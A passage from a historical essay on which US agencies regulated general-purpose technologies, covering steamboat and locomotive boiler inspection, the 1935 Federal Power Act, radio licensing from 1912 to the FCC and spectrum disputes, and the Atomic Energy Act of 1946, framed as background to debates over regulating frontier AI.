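# Who Regulates a General-Purpose Technology? Agency Jurisdiction in US History, from Steam to Frontier AI

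## What it means to regulate a technology: the cases of steam and electricity

No single federal agency regulates technology in the United States. Congress assigns subjects to agencies, such as medicines to the Food and Drug Administration and aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration, and each agency works within the laws Congress wrote for it. This works fairly well for a technology with one main use. A technology used in factories, hospitals, banks and homes is harder to assign to one agency, because an agency with power over the technology itself would have some power over all of them. Americans faced this problem with the steam engine, and later with electricity, radio, atomic energy and computers. They are now debating who, if anyone, should regulate the most capable AI systems.

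Economists call technologies such as steam and electricity general-purpose technologies. The usual definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in the mid-1990s, has three parts. The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes further invention easier in the fields that adopt it, as the steam engine did for shipping and overland transport. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars increasingly class AI as a general-purpose technology alongside steam power, electricity and the internet.

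### Statutes, hooks and agencies

A few legal terms recur in disputes over who regulates what. An agency's *jurisdiction* is the range of subjects, persons and acts over which a statute gives it power. The Federal Aviation Administration's jurisdiction covers airplanes and pilots but not trains. An *enabling statute* is a law that creates an agency or gives it new powers, such as the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which set up a commission to oversee the railroads. Such a law usually contains a *statutory hook*, the particular act or object that Congress has made subject to the agency's control. For radio, the hook was transmitting, which required a license.

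Agencies come in two main forms. An *executive department*, such as the Treasury, answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. An *independent commission* sits outside the departments and has several members, whom the law traditionally protected from dismissal at the president's will. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which grew out of the 1887 act, became the model for independent commissions. Carvão and colleagues describe that model as a combination of technical expertise and political insulation.

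*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law, and an early case involved steamboats. New York had granted one company a monopoly of steamboat traffic in its waters. Thomas Gibbons ran a competing ferry there under a federal license for the coasting trade, and in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode New York's monopoly.

An agency has only the power that Congress gives it. Neither the seriousness of a danger nor the agency's expertise enlarges its jurisdiction. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1986, when it stopped the Federal Communications Commission from overriding the states' accounting rules for local telephone service. Federal steamboat inspectors had run into the same limit in the 1850s. They had to ask the Attorney General whether they could restrict the number of passengers on a boat, and they had to apply to the Treasury before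 they could test fire-retardant paint, because their statute gave them no money for experiments (Mashaw 2008).

Congress can assign authority over a technology in two broad ways. Under *regulation by use*, each agency regulates the technology within its own field. Under *regulation by technology*, one agency regulates the technology itself, whatever its use. The history of steam illustrates this choice.

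### Steam on boats, on rails and in factories

Congress took up the uses of steam one at a time, beginning with boats. A single federal agency with power over every boiler would have made some engineering sense, because boilers burst for much the same reasons everywhere, such as weak iron, too little water or too much pressure. By 1900, though, that agency would have had inspectors in cotton mills, mines, printing works, railroad yards and power stations, with authority to shut any of them down.

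Since 1793 Congress had required vessels in the coasting trade to enroll and take out a license, mainly to help customs officers collect duties. In 1838 it required steamboats to pass a safety inspection before their owners could renew that license. The inspection was weak. An owner petitioned a federal district judge to appoint inspectors, for whom the statute set no real qualifications. The owner then paid the inspector five dollars for the hull and five for the boilers, and the inspector had only to find the boilers fit for use. Congress otherwise relied on the courts. A burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a captain or engineer whose carelessness killed someone faced a manslaughter charge.

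The law did not work. Boats covered long distances, so a captain could choose the most lenient inspector along the river, and inspectors competed for the fees. Juries would not convict men of manslaughter for simple carelessness. According to an 1848 report to the Senate by Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, which Mashaw draws on, federal prosecutors had brought only eighteen cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the nine defendants later had their penalties remitted in whole or part.

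In 1852 the U.S. Congress kept vessel licensing as a way to enforce steamboat rules but replaced nearly everything else. Customs collectors could not issue a license or other papers to a steam vessel carrying passengers until they had satisfactory evidence that it met the new rules. Salaried inspectors now tested high-pressure boilers at one and a half times their working pressure and licensed the engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors heard appeals and met every year to make rules for the whole system.

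Mashaw sees this board as a forerunner of the modern regulatory agency because it issued licenses, made rules and heard cases decades before the ICC existed. But it was much less secure than a later independent commission, because it sat inside the Treasury and a new president could remove its members. Within a year of the act, an engineer complained in *Scientific American*'s *The New Steamboat Law* that the new administration had already removed some of the best inspectors. He had heard that two of the replacements could not have stopped a steamer's engines.

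The inspectors reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. This comparison overstates the law's effect, since the earlier figure came from newspaper reports, which Mashaw thinks almost certainly exaggerated. Neither figure accounts for how much people were traveling. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) provides better figures, estimating boiler explosions and deaths per person-mile on the western rivers for every year from 1825 to 1860.

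| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 2 | 42 |

These are simple averages of the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give. Most of the fall in explosions came before 1852, as builders improved their boilers and crews learned to run them. The 1838 act had no measurable effect on the trend, but the 1852 act did. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and got about 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853, when the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 3.7, against an actual 2.2, which suggests that the law brought forward a good part of an improvement already under way.

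It is somewhat uncertain how much of the drop the law caused. A new pump that kept water in the boiler while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened, spread in the years just before 1852, and a statistical model with only eight years of data after the act cannot fully separate the pump's effect from the law's. The timing does favor the law, since the effect disappeared when the economists moved the assumed start of the drop back to 1848 or 1850.

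One possible reason Congress stopped at boats is constitutional. Congress can regulate commerce among the states, and since *Gibbons* nobody had seriously denied that this included navigation. A mill that ran its own boiler inside one state was less clearly covered. Historians disagree about how much this concern mattered at the time. *Gently Down the Stream (2002)*, a Harvard law student's paper, lists doubts about the commerce power among the most serious obstacles to the steamboat acts. Mashaw found little support for this in the documents usually cited. A House committee raised the point in 1832 but passed over it quickly and proposed its own bill, and the question hardly came up in the debates of 1838 and 1852.

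States were also poorly placed to regulate steamboats. Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky had passed steamboat safety laws before Congress did, but most of the traffic crossed state lines. In 1847 a federal judge refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat traveling from New Orleans to Pittsburgh through the waters of ten states. Factory boilers stayed in one place, so states could inspect them.

Steamboat accidents also drew public attention because a single explosion could kill a hundred people, often in full view of a city. The *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 81 people by one account and 151 by another, and Congress passed the first steamboat act that July. In *Blood and Steam*, White (2019) argues that fear of sudden, random death produced the steamboat laws and that Americans' general view of regulation had not changed much. Locomotive and factory boilers also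 killed people, but seldom so many at once.

A comparison with Britain favors this last explanation over the constitutional one. Parliament had no states to defer to and could have regulated any boiler. Yet *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip 1980) describes a division similar to the American one, in which statutes dealt with boilers on passenger ships and trains, while factory boilers never came under regular state inspection despite many deaths and repeated calls for it.

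The constitutional argument also doesn't explain why Congress took so long to regulate locomotive boilers. By 1855 the steamboat board was receiving requests to inspect locomotives and engines on land, which lay outside its jurisdiction. In 1874 a Senate committee cited the steamboat acts as proof that Congress could regulate every mode of interstate transport. Yet Congress did not regulate locomotive boilers until 1911.

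Congress regulated locomotive boilers through the railroads' legal status as common carriers, businesses that must serve everyone on reasonable terms. It barred them from using a steam locomotive in interstate or foreign traffic unless its boiler was safe. Each railroad filed its own inspection rules, the Interstate Commerce Commission approved or changed them, and fifty district inspectors checked that the railroads followed them. An inspector who found a bad boiler could take it out of service by written notice, and the order stood while the railroad appealed. In 1915, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, Congress extended the law from the boiler to the entire locomotive. *Running Out of Steam* (2007), an economic history of the inspection service, credits it with sharply reducing locomotive defects through the 1920s, but at a high cost, and finds that the gains stalled after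 1932.

Factory boilers never got a federal inspector of this kind. Insurers did much of the inspecting instead. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its engineers to examine the boilers it covered, which gave owners a reason to keep them sound. This check had failed early for steamboats, because by 1842 underwriters had stopped covering their losses from boiler explosions. States followed slowly. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then published a model code in 1915, which many states and cities wrote into their laws.

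So different bodies oversaw the same machine depending on where it was used: the Treasury's inspectors on a passenger steamer, the ICC on an interstate railroad, and an insurer or a state in a mill. The rules also differed among steamboats, because the 1852 act did not apply to ferries, tugs, towing boats or small canal steamers. A tug with a boiler identical to a passenger boat's stayed under the weak rules of 1838.

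### Electricity and the line of 1935

The trouble over regulating electricity began with prices. States had regulated their electric companies since the early twentieth century, usually through public utility commissions that approved rates. That worked while each company made and sold its power in one state. In the 1920s a Rhode Island company sold current under a long-term contract to a company that served Attleboro, just over the border in Massachusetts. The Rhode Island commission found the contract price too low and approved a higher one. The Supreme Court struck down the increase in 1927. It held that Rhode Island could not set the price of a sale in interstate commerce, and by the same reasoning Massachusetts could not set it either. Only Congress could regulate such prices, and it had not authorized any agency to do so.

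From 1927 to 1935, no agency regulated interstate wholesale sales of electricity, meaning sales to a buyer who will resell the power. Lawyers still call this the Attleboro gap. Congress closed it with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave the Federal Power Commission jurisdiction over interstate transmission and wholesale sales. States kept authority over retail sales, local distribution and most decisions about power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission replaced the Federal Power Commission in 1977 and still regulates the federal share.

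The legal line between wholesale and retail sales is clear but hard to apply, because wholesale and retail prices move together. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the federal commission's rule setting the payments that wholesale market operators make to consumers who cut their use at busy hours. Opponents said the rule in effect regulated retail sales, but the Court found that the commission was acting on the wholesale market, even if the rule affected retail customers.

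The act also left out most of the uses that make electricity a general-purpose technology. The commission's power over wholesale sales gave it no authority over factory motors or household wiring. State and local governments, private standards bodies and later other federal agencies set rules for those, each for its own reasons.

Two questions help show what mattered in the histories of steam and electricity, and they apply equally well to later technologies. The first is which hook Congress used, meaning the activity or object that gives an agency its jurisdiction. Hooks have ranged from the sale of power across a state line to the possession of fissionable material, and an agency keeps its authority only as long as the activity it cares about has to involve the hook. The second is who oversees whatever the hook doesn't cover. This may be a state, an insurer or another agency, but between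 1927 and 1935 nobody oversaw power sold from one state into another.

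## Radio and spectrum: one licensing commission, 1912–1934

Congress divided the oversight of steam according to where the boiler stood, but since 1927 a single commission has licensed radio transmitters for broadcasters, shipping lines, police departments and taxi companies alike. This makes radio the clearest American case of regulation by technology. Congress chose a single regulator because radio signals, unlike boilers, interfere with one another.

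A radio station transmits at a certain frequency, measured in cycles per second, and listeners tune their receivers to that frequency to hear it. (Engineers in the 1920s often spoke of wavelength instead, which gets shorter as frequency rises.) If two stations within range use the same frequency, the receiver picks up both, and the listener may understand neither. Stations on slightly different frequencies can also interfere with each other, because their waves combine to produce a steady whistle. A radio operator with perfect equipment can therefore still lose his audience when someone else goes on the air nearby, whereas a steamboat owner could make his own boiler safe whatever other owners did.

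### The act of 1912

Early radio users were mostly ships, coastal stations, the armed forces and amateurs, who sent each other messages in Morse code. In August 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank, Congress made it a misdemeanor to transmit across state lines, to a foreign country or from a ship in interstate or foreign trade without a license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Offenders faced a fine of up to $500 and could lose their equipment. The act exempted the federal government's own stations, as well as messages within one state if the signal had no effect outside it.

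Congress wrote most of the operating rules into the statute. Commercial stations could not use wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 meters, which were left to the government. Amateurs needed special permission to use wavelengths above 200 meters or more than one kilowatt of power. Every station had to give way to a distress call. Where private stations interfered with a naval station, they had to stay off the air for the first fifteen minutes of each hour, and the navy could transmit only during those minutes. Customs collectors helped enforce these rules, as they had the steamboat laws. The Secretary could waive a rule where no interference would follow, but the act did not expressly authorize him to write new ones.

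These rules suited telegraph operators, who sent short messages and could take turns, but worked poorly for broadcasters, who wanted to hold one frequency for hours every night.

### How the Commerce Secretary lost his authority

KDKA in Pittsburgh, usually counted as the first commercial station, went on the air in November 1920 with election returns. Between November 1921 and July 1922, the Commerce Department licensed more than 450 broadcasting stations. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, assigned them wavelengths and hours and called industry conferences on how to share the air. The Radio Service Bulletin (1922) reported that the first conference asked Congress to give the Secretary adequate legal authority. Congress did not act, and Hoover then lost his powers in three steps.

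The first dispute began when Intercity Radio's license for a New York station expired in 1921 and Hoover refused to renew it. According to case briefs from Bethel University, he said he could find no wavelength for the station that would not interfere with others. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 1923. It held that Congress had meant to reduce interference, not eliminate it, and that the Secretary had to license any applicant who met the statute's conditions. He could still choose the frequency, according to the Supreme Court's later summary of the case, which vLex's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923) reprints.

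The second step also took away that choice. Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, held a license to broadcast at 332.4 meters for two hours on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting at other hours on 329.5 meters, a channel the United States had agreed to leave to Canada. The government prosecuted, and Zenith did not dispute the facts.

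In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), the federal district court in Chicago ruled for the company. Judge Wilkerson wrote that Congress had put its own regulations in the act and had "withheld from [the Secretary] the power to prescribe additional regulations." The act did require a license to state a station's hours, but he read this as referring to the rule on sharing time with naval stations. He found that Congress had given the Secretary no standard for dividing an evening between Zenith and General Electric, and he doubted that a law giving one official such open discretion would be constitutional. Because this was a criminal case, he resolved the ambiguity in Zenith's favor.

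Two courts had now disagreed about whether Hoover could choose frequencies, so he asked the Justice Department which was right. In July 1926 the acting Attorney General, William Donovan, took the narrower view of Hoover's authority. According to the opinion in a later case, *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co.*, Donovan concluded that the Secretary had no authority to assign channels, fix hours, limit a station's power or issue licenses for a limited time. The Secretary still had to license everyone who applied. Hoover then stopped trying to control how stations used the airwaves.

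More than 200 new stations then went on the air in less than a year, according to Time's *Radio*, an article from the following decade. The new Federal Radio Commission (1927) reported to Congress that by the spring of 1927 there were 732 broadcasting stations for 89 wavelengths, or about eight to each. Forty-one of the stations used or overlapped the six channels set aside for Canada. Another 129 had moved to frequencies between the regular ones, and each of these interfered on three channels, its own and the regular channel on either side.

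### The compromise of 1927

By this time almost everyone in Washington wanted a new law, but the two houses disagreed about who should administer it. The House bill gave the job to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department already had the inspectors and files. The Senate bill created a separate commission. Several senators did not want a single cabinet officer, especially one with obvious presidential ambitions, to decide who could speak to the public by radio. President Coolidge told Congress in December 1926 that he wanted no more independent agencies, and proposed a board that would meet only to settle disputes and would leave everything else to the Commerce Department.

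The Radio Act of 1927, which Coolidge signed in February, was a compromise that divided licensing authority by date. A five-member Federal Radio Commission would hold the licensing power for one year after its first meeting. The Secretary of Commerce would then take over routine licensing, and the commission would only hear appeals, decide contested applications and revoke licenses. Commissioners' pay followed the same schedule, at $10,000 for the first year and $30 for each day worked after that.

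The handover never took place. Congress extended the commission's full powers a year at a time and then, in December 1929, indefinitely. The temporary commission became the permanent regulator of American radio largely because it always had too much unfinished work for a handover.

Congress took some care to keep any one faction from controlling the commission. Each member came from a different region of the country, no more than three could belong to the same party, and none could have a financial interest in radio. Members served staggered six-year terms. But the act did not require the president to have a reason for dismissing them.

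The new law also fixed each defect the courts had found. The commission could refuse a license, assign frequencies, set stations' power and hours, and make rules to prevent interference. Broadcasting licenses lasted three years at most. Applicants had to waive any claim to a frequency based on prior use, and the act stated that a license granted the use of a channel but not ownership of it.

Congress supplied the standard Judge Wilkerson had found missing by telling the commission to act as "public convenience, interest, or necessity" required. Similar wording was already common in state laws on railroads and utilities, where a commission might have to decide whether a town needed a second bus line, but the radio act did not define it. Henry Bellows, one of the first commissioners, told the League of Women Voters in April 1927 that these words were all the guidance Congress had given, and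 called the job "a rather appalling responsibility." The act forbade the commission to censor programs. But there were too few channels for the existing stations, so the commission had to weigh opera against church services and market reports against jazz, and Bellows admitted that this was in effect a kind of censorship.

The commission had so little money that it worked from rooms Hoover lent it in the Commerce Department. It first cleared the Canadian channels, moved the 129 stray stations back to regular frequencies, and fixed the spacing between channels at 10 kilocycles (now called kilohertz), because closer spacing produced an audible whistle. In June 1927 it put new short-term licenses into effect for the whole broadcast band.

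Courts had some trouble deciding how closely to supervise the commission. The 1927 act let the federal appeals court in Washington take new evidence and substitute its own decision, which made the court something like a second radio commission. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, the Supreme Court refused in 1930 to hear an appeal from one of these proceedings because they were not really judicial. Congress then limited the appeals court to questions of law and told it to accept findings of fact supported by substantial evidence. For most of the 1930s the commission almost never lost in court.

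The vague standard eventually let the commission, by then the FCC, regulate the national networks, which needed no license to operate as networks. By the end of 1938, stations affiliated with the networks used 97 percent of the country's nighttime broadcasting power, and NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85 percent. Their contracts could stop a local station from carrying anyone else's programs, so when the Mutual network bought the rights to the 1939 World Series, NBC and CBS affiliates had to turn the games down. In 1941 the FCC adopted rules denying licenses to stations that signed certain kinds of contract with networks. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943. A power that Congress had created to deal with interference now covered business agreements between companies, at least when one of them held a license.

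### The merger of 1934 and the states

In 1910 Congress had made interstate telephone and telegraph companies common carriers under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which was busy with railroads and paid these companies limited attention. Early in his presidency, Franklin Roosevelt asked a committee to study the agencies involved in communications, and it recommended combining them. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate and foreign communication "by wire and radio," and gave it the Federal Radio Commission's duties and the ICC's authority over telephones and telegraphs.

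The merger made the FCC responsible for two sets of rules. Telephone companies kept their duties as common carriers, and the FCC could review their rates. Broadcasters could turn customers away and set their own advertising rates, but they needed licenses that the FCC might not renew. Cable television, computer networks and broadband did not fit easily into either set of rules, and the FCC's claims of authority over each led to long disputes.

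States had very different shares of authority over radio and telephones. Both radio acts left a small space for local signals. The 1927 act covered a transmission within one state only if its effects, or the interference it caused, crossed the state's border. Towns were regulating radio before the 1927 act. Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Regulation before Regulation*, describes Atchison, Kansas, a town of 12,600 where residents had strung some 300 aerials from electric poles carrying up to 2,300 volts. In 1923 its commissioners made it unlawful to cause unnecessary electrical disturbances in the atmosphere within city limits.

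Federal judges soon closed the gap. In *Whitehurst v. Grimes* (1927), a court struck down a local tax on radio operators, declaring that all radio communications are interstate, and later courts repeated this without much examination. Kirkpatrick thinks the result was less inevitable than lawyers of the time made it sound. He argues that state radio boards would have been possible, since the states and Washington shared authority over telephones, which also carried interstate traffic. The courts' legal reasoning was indeed thin, but physics supported their conclusion in most cases. Even a modest station can carry across a state line at night, and someone would have had to reconcile each state's frequency assignments with the others'.

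Telephone regulation remained divided between federal and state governments. The 1934 act denied the FCC jurisdiction over the charges, services and facilities of intrastate communication service, and state commissions continued to set local rates. The Supreme Court relied on this provision in its 1986 decision on state accounting rules. Unlike radio waves, a telephone company's costs can be divided, at least roughly, between local and long-distance calls.

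### Could property rights have done the job?

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that officials and judges were mistaken to justify licensing by the scarcity of frequencies, because almost everything in an economy is scarce. Two people cannot use the same field to grow wheat and park cars at the same time, yet no federal commission chooses between them. The law gives one person an exclusive right to the field, and whoever values it most can buy it. Coase thought the government should define rights to frequencies in the same way and auction them.

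He also argued that the variety of radio's uses counted against having a single regulator. A frequency might go to the police, a taxi company, an oil company doing geophysical surveys or a film studio keeping in touch with its stars. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes him suggesting that such variety makes prices especially useful. The same reasoning applies to any general-purpose technology, since the more kinds of users there are, the harder it is for a commission to judge which should have priority.

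The economist Thomas Hazlett agreed with Coase's remedy but rejected his history. In a 1990 article he argued that Congress knew about the property option and deliberately killed it. His main evidence was a Chicago case, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. The Chicago Tribune's station had built up an audience on one frequency, and in the confusion of 1926 the Oak Leaves station moved to a nearby frequency. That November a state judge ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away because the Tribune had been there first. A newspaper reported that a court had recognized property rights in the air for the first time (reproduced in Hazlett's slides, *The Political Spectrum*, Clemson University, 2015).

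Hazlett argues that ordinary courts were about to solve interference case by case, but that Hoover wanted licensing tied to the public interest and let the confusion spread to force Congress to act. On Hazlett's account, established broadcasters got protection from newcomers, and politicians got influence over a powerful medium. A review published by the Hoover Institution blames the chaos on Hoover's decision to stop enforcing rights that his department had protected until then.

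The Commerce Department had routinely transferred a license to whoever bought the station, so something like a market in frequencies already existed when the Federal Radio Commission held its first hearings in March 1927. At those hearings, industry representatives were united against widening the broadcast band to make room for more stations.

Hazlett's emphasis on *Oak Leaves* is harder to accept. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) reports the economist Charlotte Twight's objection that Congress was moving toward a radio law months before the ruling. The ruling also came from a single state trial court, though the historian Hugh Aitken, who grants this, adds that the industry discussed it widely and that it could have become a precedent. In January 1926, ten months before *Oak Leaves*, Senator Robert Howell proposed making broadcasters give up any claim to own a wavelength.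 His proposal supports Hazlett's view that legislators understood the property option, but it means that the Chicago judge did not provoke them into rejecting it.

Moss and Fein's own reply is that Congress cared less about efficiency than about political power. Representative Luther Johnson argued on the House floor in 1926 that if one company bought every newspaper in the country, a rival could always start another, but nobody could do the same if it bought the limited number of radio stations. Senator James Couzens pressed the Commerce Department's lawyer on whether a single buyer could take over Chicago by purchasing stations one after another. The 1927 act then denied licenses to foreigners and to anyone a court had found guilty of monopolizing radio. Moss and Fein observe that the ban on foreign owners would be a strange way to favor incumbent broadcasters, since it reduced the number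 of potential buyers for their stations.

This explains well why Congress rejected a market, but it is a weaker defense of what Congress created. The 1938 network figures show that broadcasting became concentrated anyway, under a commission that had the power to prevent it. Moss and Fein concede that federal policy favored the large commercial broadcasters, and suggest that regulators thought these companies were unlikely to abuse their position. Antitrust law and a limit on how many stations one owner could hold might have met the political worry while letting prices allocate frequencies. This is hard to know because no country tried a market in frequencies at the time.

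Coase eventually won much of the practical argument. Congress authorized spectrum auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first one in 1994. Winning bidders still get a license with an end date and conditions, however, and the government still decides which bands to sell. Other bands require no individual license. Wi-Fi routers, for example, can share these bands as long as they stay within FCC power limits. *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that Coase's reasoning supports this mix of licensed and unlicensed bands as well as auctions.

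### The government's own frequencies

The FCC has never controlled the whole spectrum. The 1912 act exempted government stations from licensing, the 1927 act had the president assign their frequencies, and the 1934 act kept that rule. The FCC's authority over frequencies therefore covers only what Middle Tennessee State University's *Federal Radio Commission* calls the nongovernmental uses of the spectrum. The president assigns frequencies to all federal transmitters, including the military's radars and the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) control towers. Since 1978, presidents have done this through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office in the Commerce Department, with advice from a committee of the agencies that use radio.

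Federal and non-federal users share many bands, and a signal in one band can interfere with equipment in the next. Neither the FCC nor NTIA can overrule the other, so they have to negotiate, usually without anyone outside the two agencies noticing.

A dispute over mobile phones and airplanes was an exception. In 2020 the FCC decided to open frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to 5G phone service. Radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground, use 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. The FCC judged the gap wide enough for well-designed altimeters, but the FAA worried that older ones could pick up strong signals from outside their band and give a false height during a landing in fog. In December 2020 the FAA and the Transportation Department asked NTIA to have the FCC postpone the auction, but NTIA did not put their letter into the FCC's record. The auction went ahead, and wireless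 companies bid about $81 billion.

The FAA had no power over phone towers, so in December 2021 it used its power over aircraft to prohibit certain low-visibility landings where 5G signals might interfere. Verizon and AT&T delayed their launch twice. When they started the service in January 2022, they held back towers near airports, but several foreign airlines still canceled flights. The carriers had paid for clearly defined frequencies and were keeping to them. The dispute was over how well aircraft receivers should reject signals on neighboring frequencies. The auction had not settled that question, and a license to transmit does not address it. Property rights of the kind Coase proposed would have raised the same question, though two private owners might have bargained over it sooner.

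The agencies worked around the problem without changing which agency controls what. The FCC and NTIA rewrote their coordination agreement in August 2022, airlines fitted filters or new altimeters, and from February 2024 the FAA required the equipment on scheduled airliners. The phone companies agreed to keep limiting their signals near airports until January 2028. In a 2025 budget law, Congress ordered the FCC to auction at least 100 megahertz more, between 3.98 and 4.2 gigahertz, by July 2027, which will bring phone signals closer to the frequencies altimeters use. The FCC proposed in November 2025 to sell up to 180 megahertz, and in January 2026 the FAA proposed requiring aircraft to carry altimeters that can tolerate the closer signals.

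## Atomic energy as a government monopoly, 1945–1954

Unlike radio in 1927, atomic energy had no private industry for a new commission to accommodate. In 1945 the Army's Manhattan Project owned the American plants that could make explosive material for atomic bombs, and Congress had to decide who would run them in peacetime. The controls it chose were probably the strictest it has ever placed on a technology. From 1946 to 1954 the federal government owned the material and the plants, limited private patents, and treated much of the knowledge as secret by law.

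### Why Congress chose a monopoly

The government monopolized atomic energy mainly because a peaceful atomic industry would use the same materials as a bomb, so a private power station looked like a possible weapons plant in 1945. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and produces heat to generate electricity, while a bomb lets the reaction run away in about a millionth of a second. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, and a plant that concentrates it for reactors can concentrate it further for weapons. A reactor also turns some of its ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb too.

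In October 1945, President Truman asked Congress for legislation on atomic energy, which he thought might prove more revolutionary than the wheel, the use of metals or the steam engine (Truman Library, 1945). He wanted a commission to control the raw materials, whether they were meant for peaceful or military use. He conceded that this might seem drastic, but called the forces involved "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts." The following February, he wrote to Senator Brien McMahon that the disadvantages of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce these substances (Truman Library, 1946).

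American diplomats made the same argument abroad. In March 1946 a State Department group proposed an international authority to control the dangerous stages of atomic work. The Department of Energy credits the group's report mainly to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group reasoned that peaceful and military programs shared most of their steps, so inspectors could not rely on a country's stated intentions. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

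Secrecy was a weaker reason for a monopoly, at least over the long run. Truman told Congress that scientists almost unanimously believed the essential theory was already widely known. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime research, had estimated in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. Keeping manufacturing methods secret might preserve that lead for a while, but they did not expect it to stop other countries from building a bomb.

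### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

Two War Department lawyers wrote the first bill, modeling its commission on the Manhattan Project. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on October 3, 1945, the day of Truman's message. It provided for nine part-time commissioners and a powerful full-time administrator and deputy, both of whom could be serving military officers. Anyone who broke its security rules could go to prison for ten years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, supported the bill, as did Bush and Conant. Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found it acceptable.

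May allowed only one day of hearings. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories already objected that the bill would keep research under military control, and the rushed hearing gave them a grievance the public could easily understand. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they set up a federation in Washington with a small office and one secretary, and won support from groups including the League of Women Voters and the Farm Bureau. May added a second day, at which the physicists Leo Szilard and H. L. Anderson warned that the bill's strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

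McMahon, who chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill on December 20. It proposed a commission of five full-time members, none of them serving military officers, and gave scientists more freedom to share their research. McMahon presented the choice as one between civilian and military control, which was somewhat unfair, since the first bill also proposed a mainly civilian commission. Both bills gave one commission control of the whole field, and they differed mostly over who would run it and how freely scientists could share their work.

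The scientists won on the first point but lost much of the second. In February 1946 news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. Groves told McMahon's committee in a closed session that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the bomb project to Soviet agents. The senators then rewrote the bill's section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination" to "Control". The final act allowed the death penalty, if a jury recommended it, for disclosing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States. That was far harsher than the ten-year sentence that had alarmed the scientists.

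The House still wanted one military member on the commission but, according to Time, backed down when Vandenberg and other senators refused. Truman signed the act on August 1, 1946. The scientists' campaign and May's clumsy handling of the hearings probably decided who would run the commission, but the spy scare had more influence on what it would keep secret.

### How the 1946 act worked

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. After the first two years, members served staggered five-year terms. The president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," a protection that the radio commissioners of 1927 had lacked. The act barred commissioners from any other employment, which in practice excluded serving military officers, though it did not require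 commissioners to be civilians.

The commission regulated atomic energy and also owned a large industrial operation. In its first report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) described taking over an organization with more than 5,000 direct employees and more than 50,000 contractor employees. Its property included 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and nearly 400,000 at Hanford, Washington, where the government made plutonium. Companies such as General Electric ran the plants under contract.

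The act's controls followed the material from the mine to the finished product:

- **Ore.** Uranium and thorium were "source material." A miner could dig them up without a license, but nobody could transfer, receive or export more than trivial amounts without one.
- **Fissionable material.** This meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the commission found could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. The commission owned all of it. It could let a laboratory or hospital hold some, but never enough for a bomb, and had to take it back from anyone who ignored its safety standards.
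- **Plants.** The commission owned every facility that made fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a weapon within a reasonable time.
- **Uses.** Industrial use of fissionable material or atomic energy required a license. Before issuing the first license for any kind of use, the commission had to report on its social, political, economic and international effects, and Congress then had 90 days in session to respond.

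The commission also could not license any use that produced fissionable material. Because a uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, a private utility had no legal way to own a power reactor until Congress opened the field to private licensees in 1954.

Congress also limited patents so that no inventor could block the government's work. It barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation to their owners. Inventors in this field had to report their discoveries to the commission. An inventor could still patent a peaceful device, but the commission had to let its licensees use the patent for a reasonable royalty whenever the act's purposes required it.

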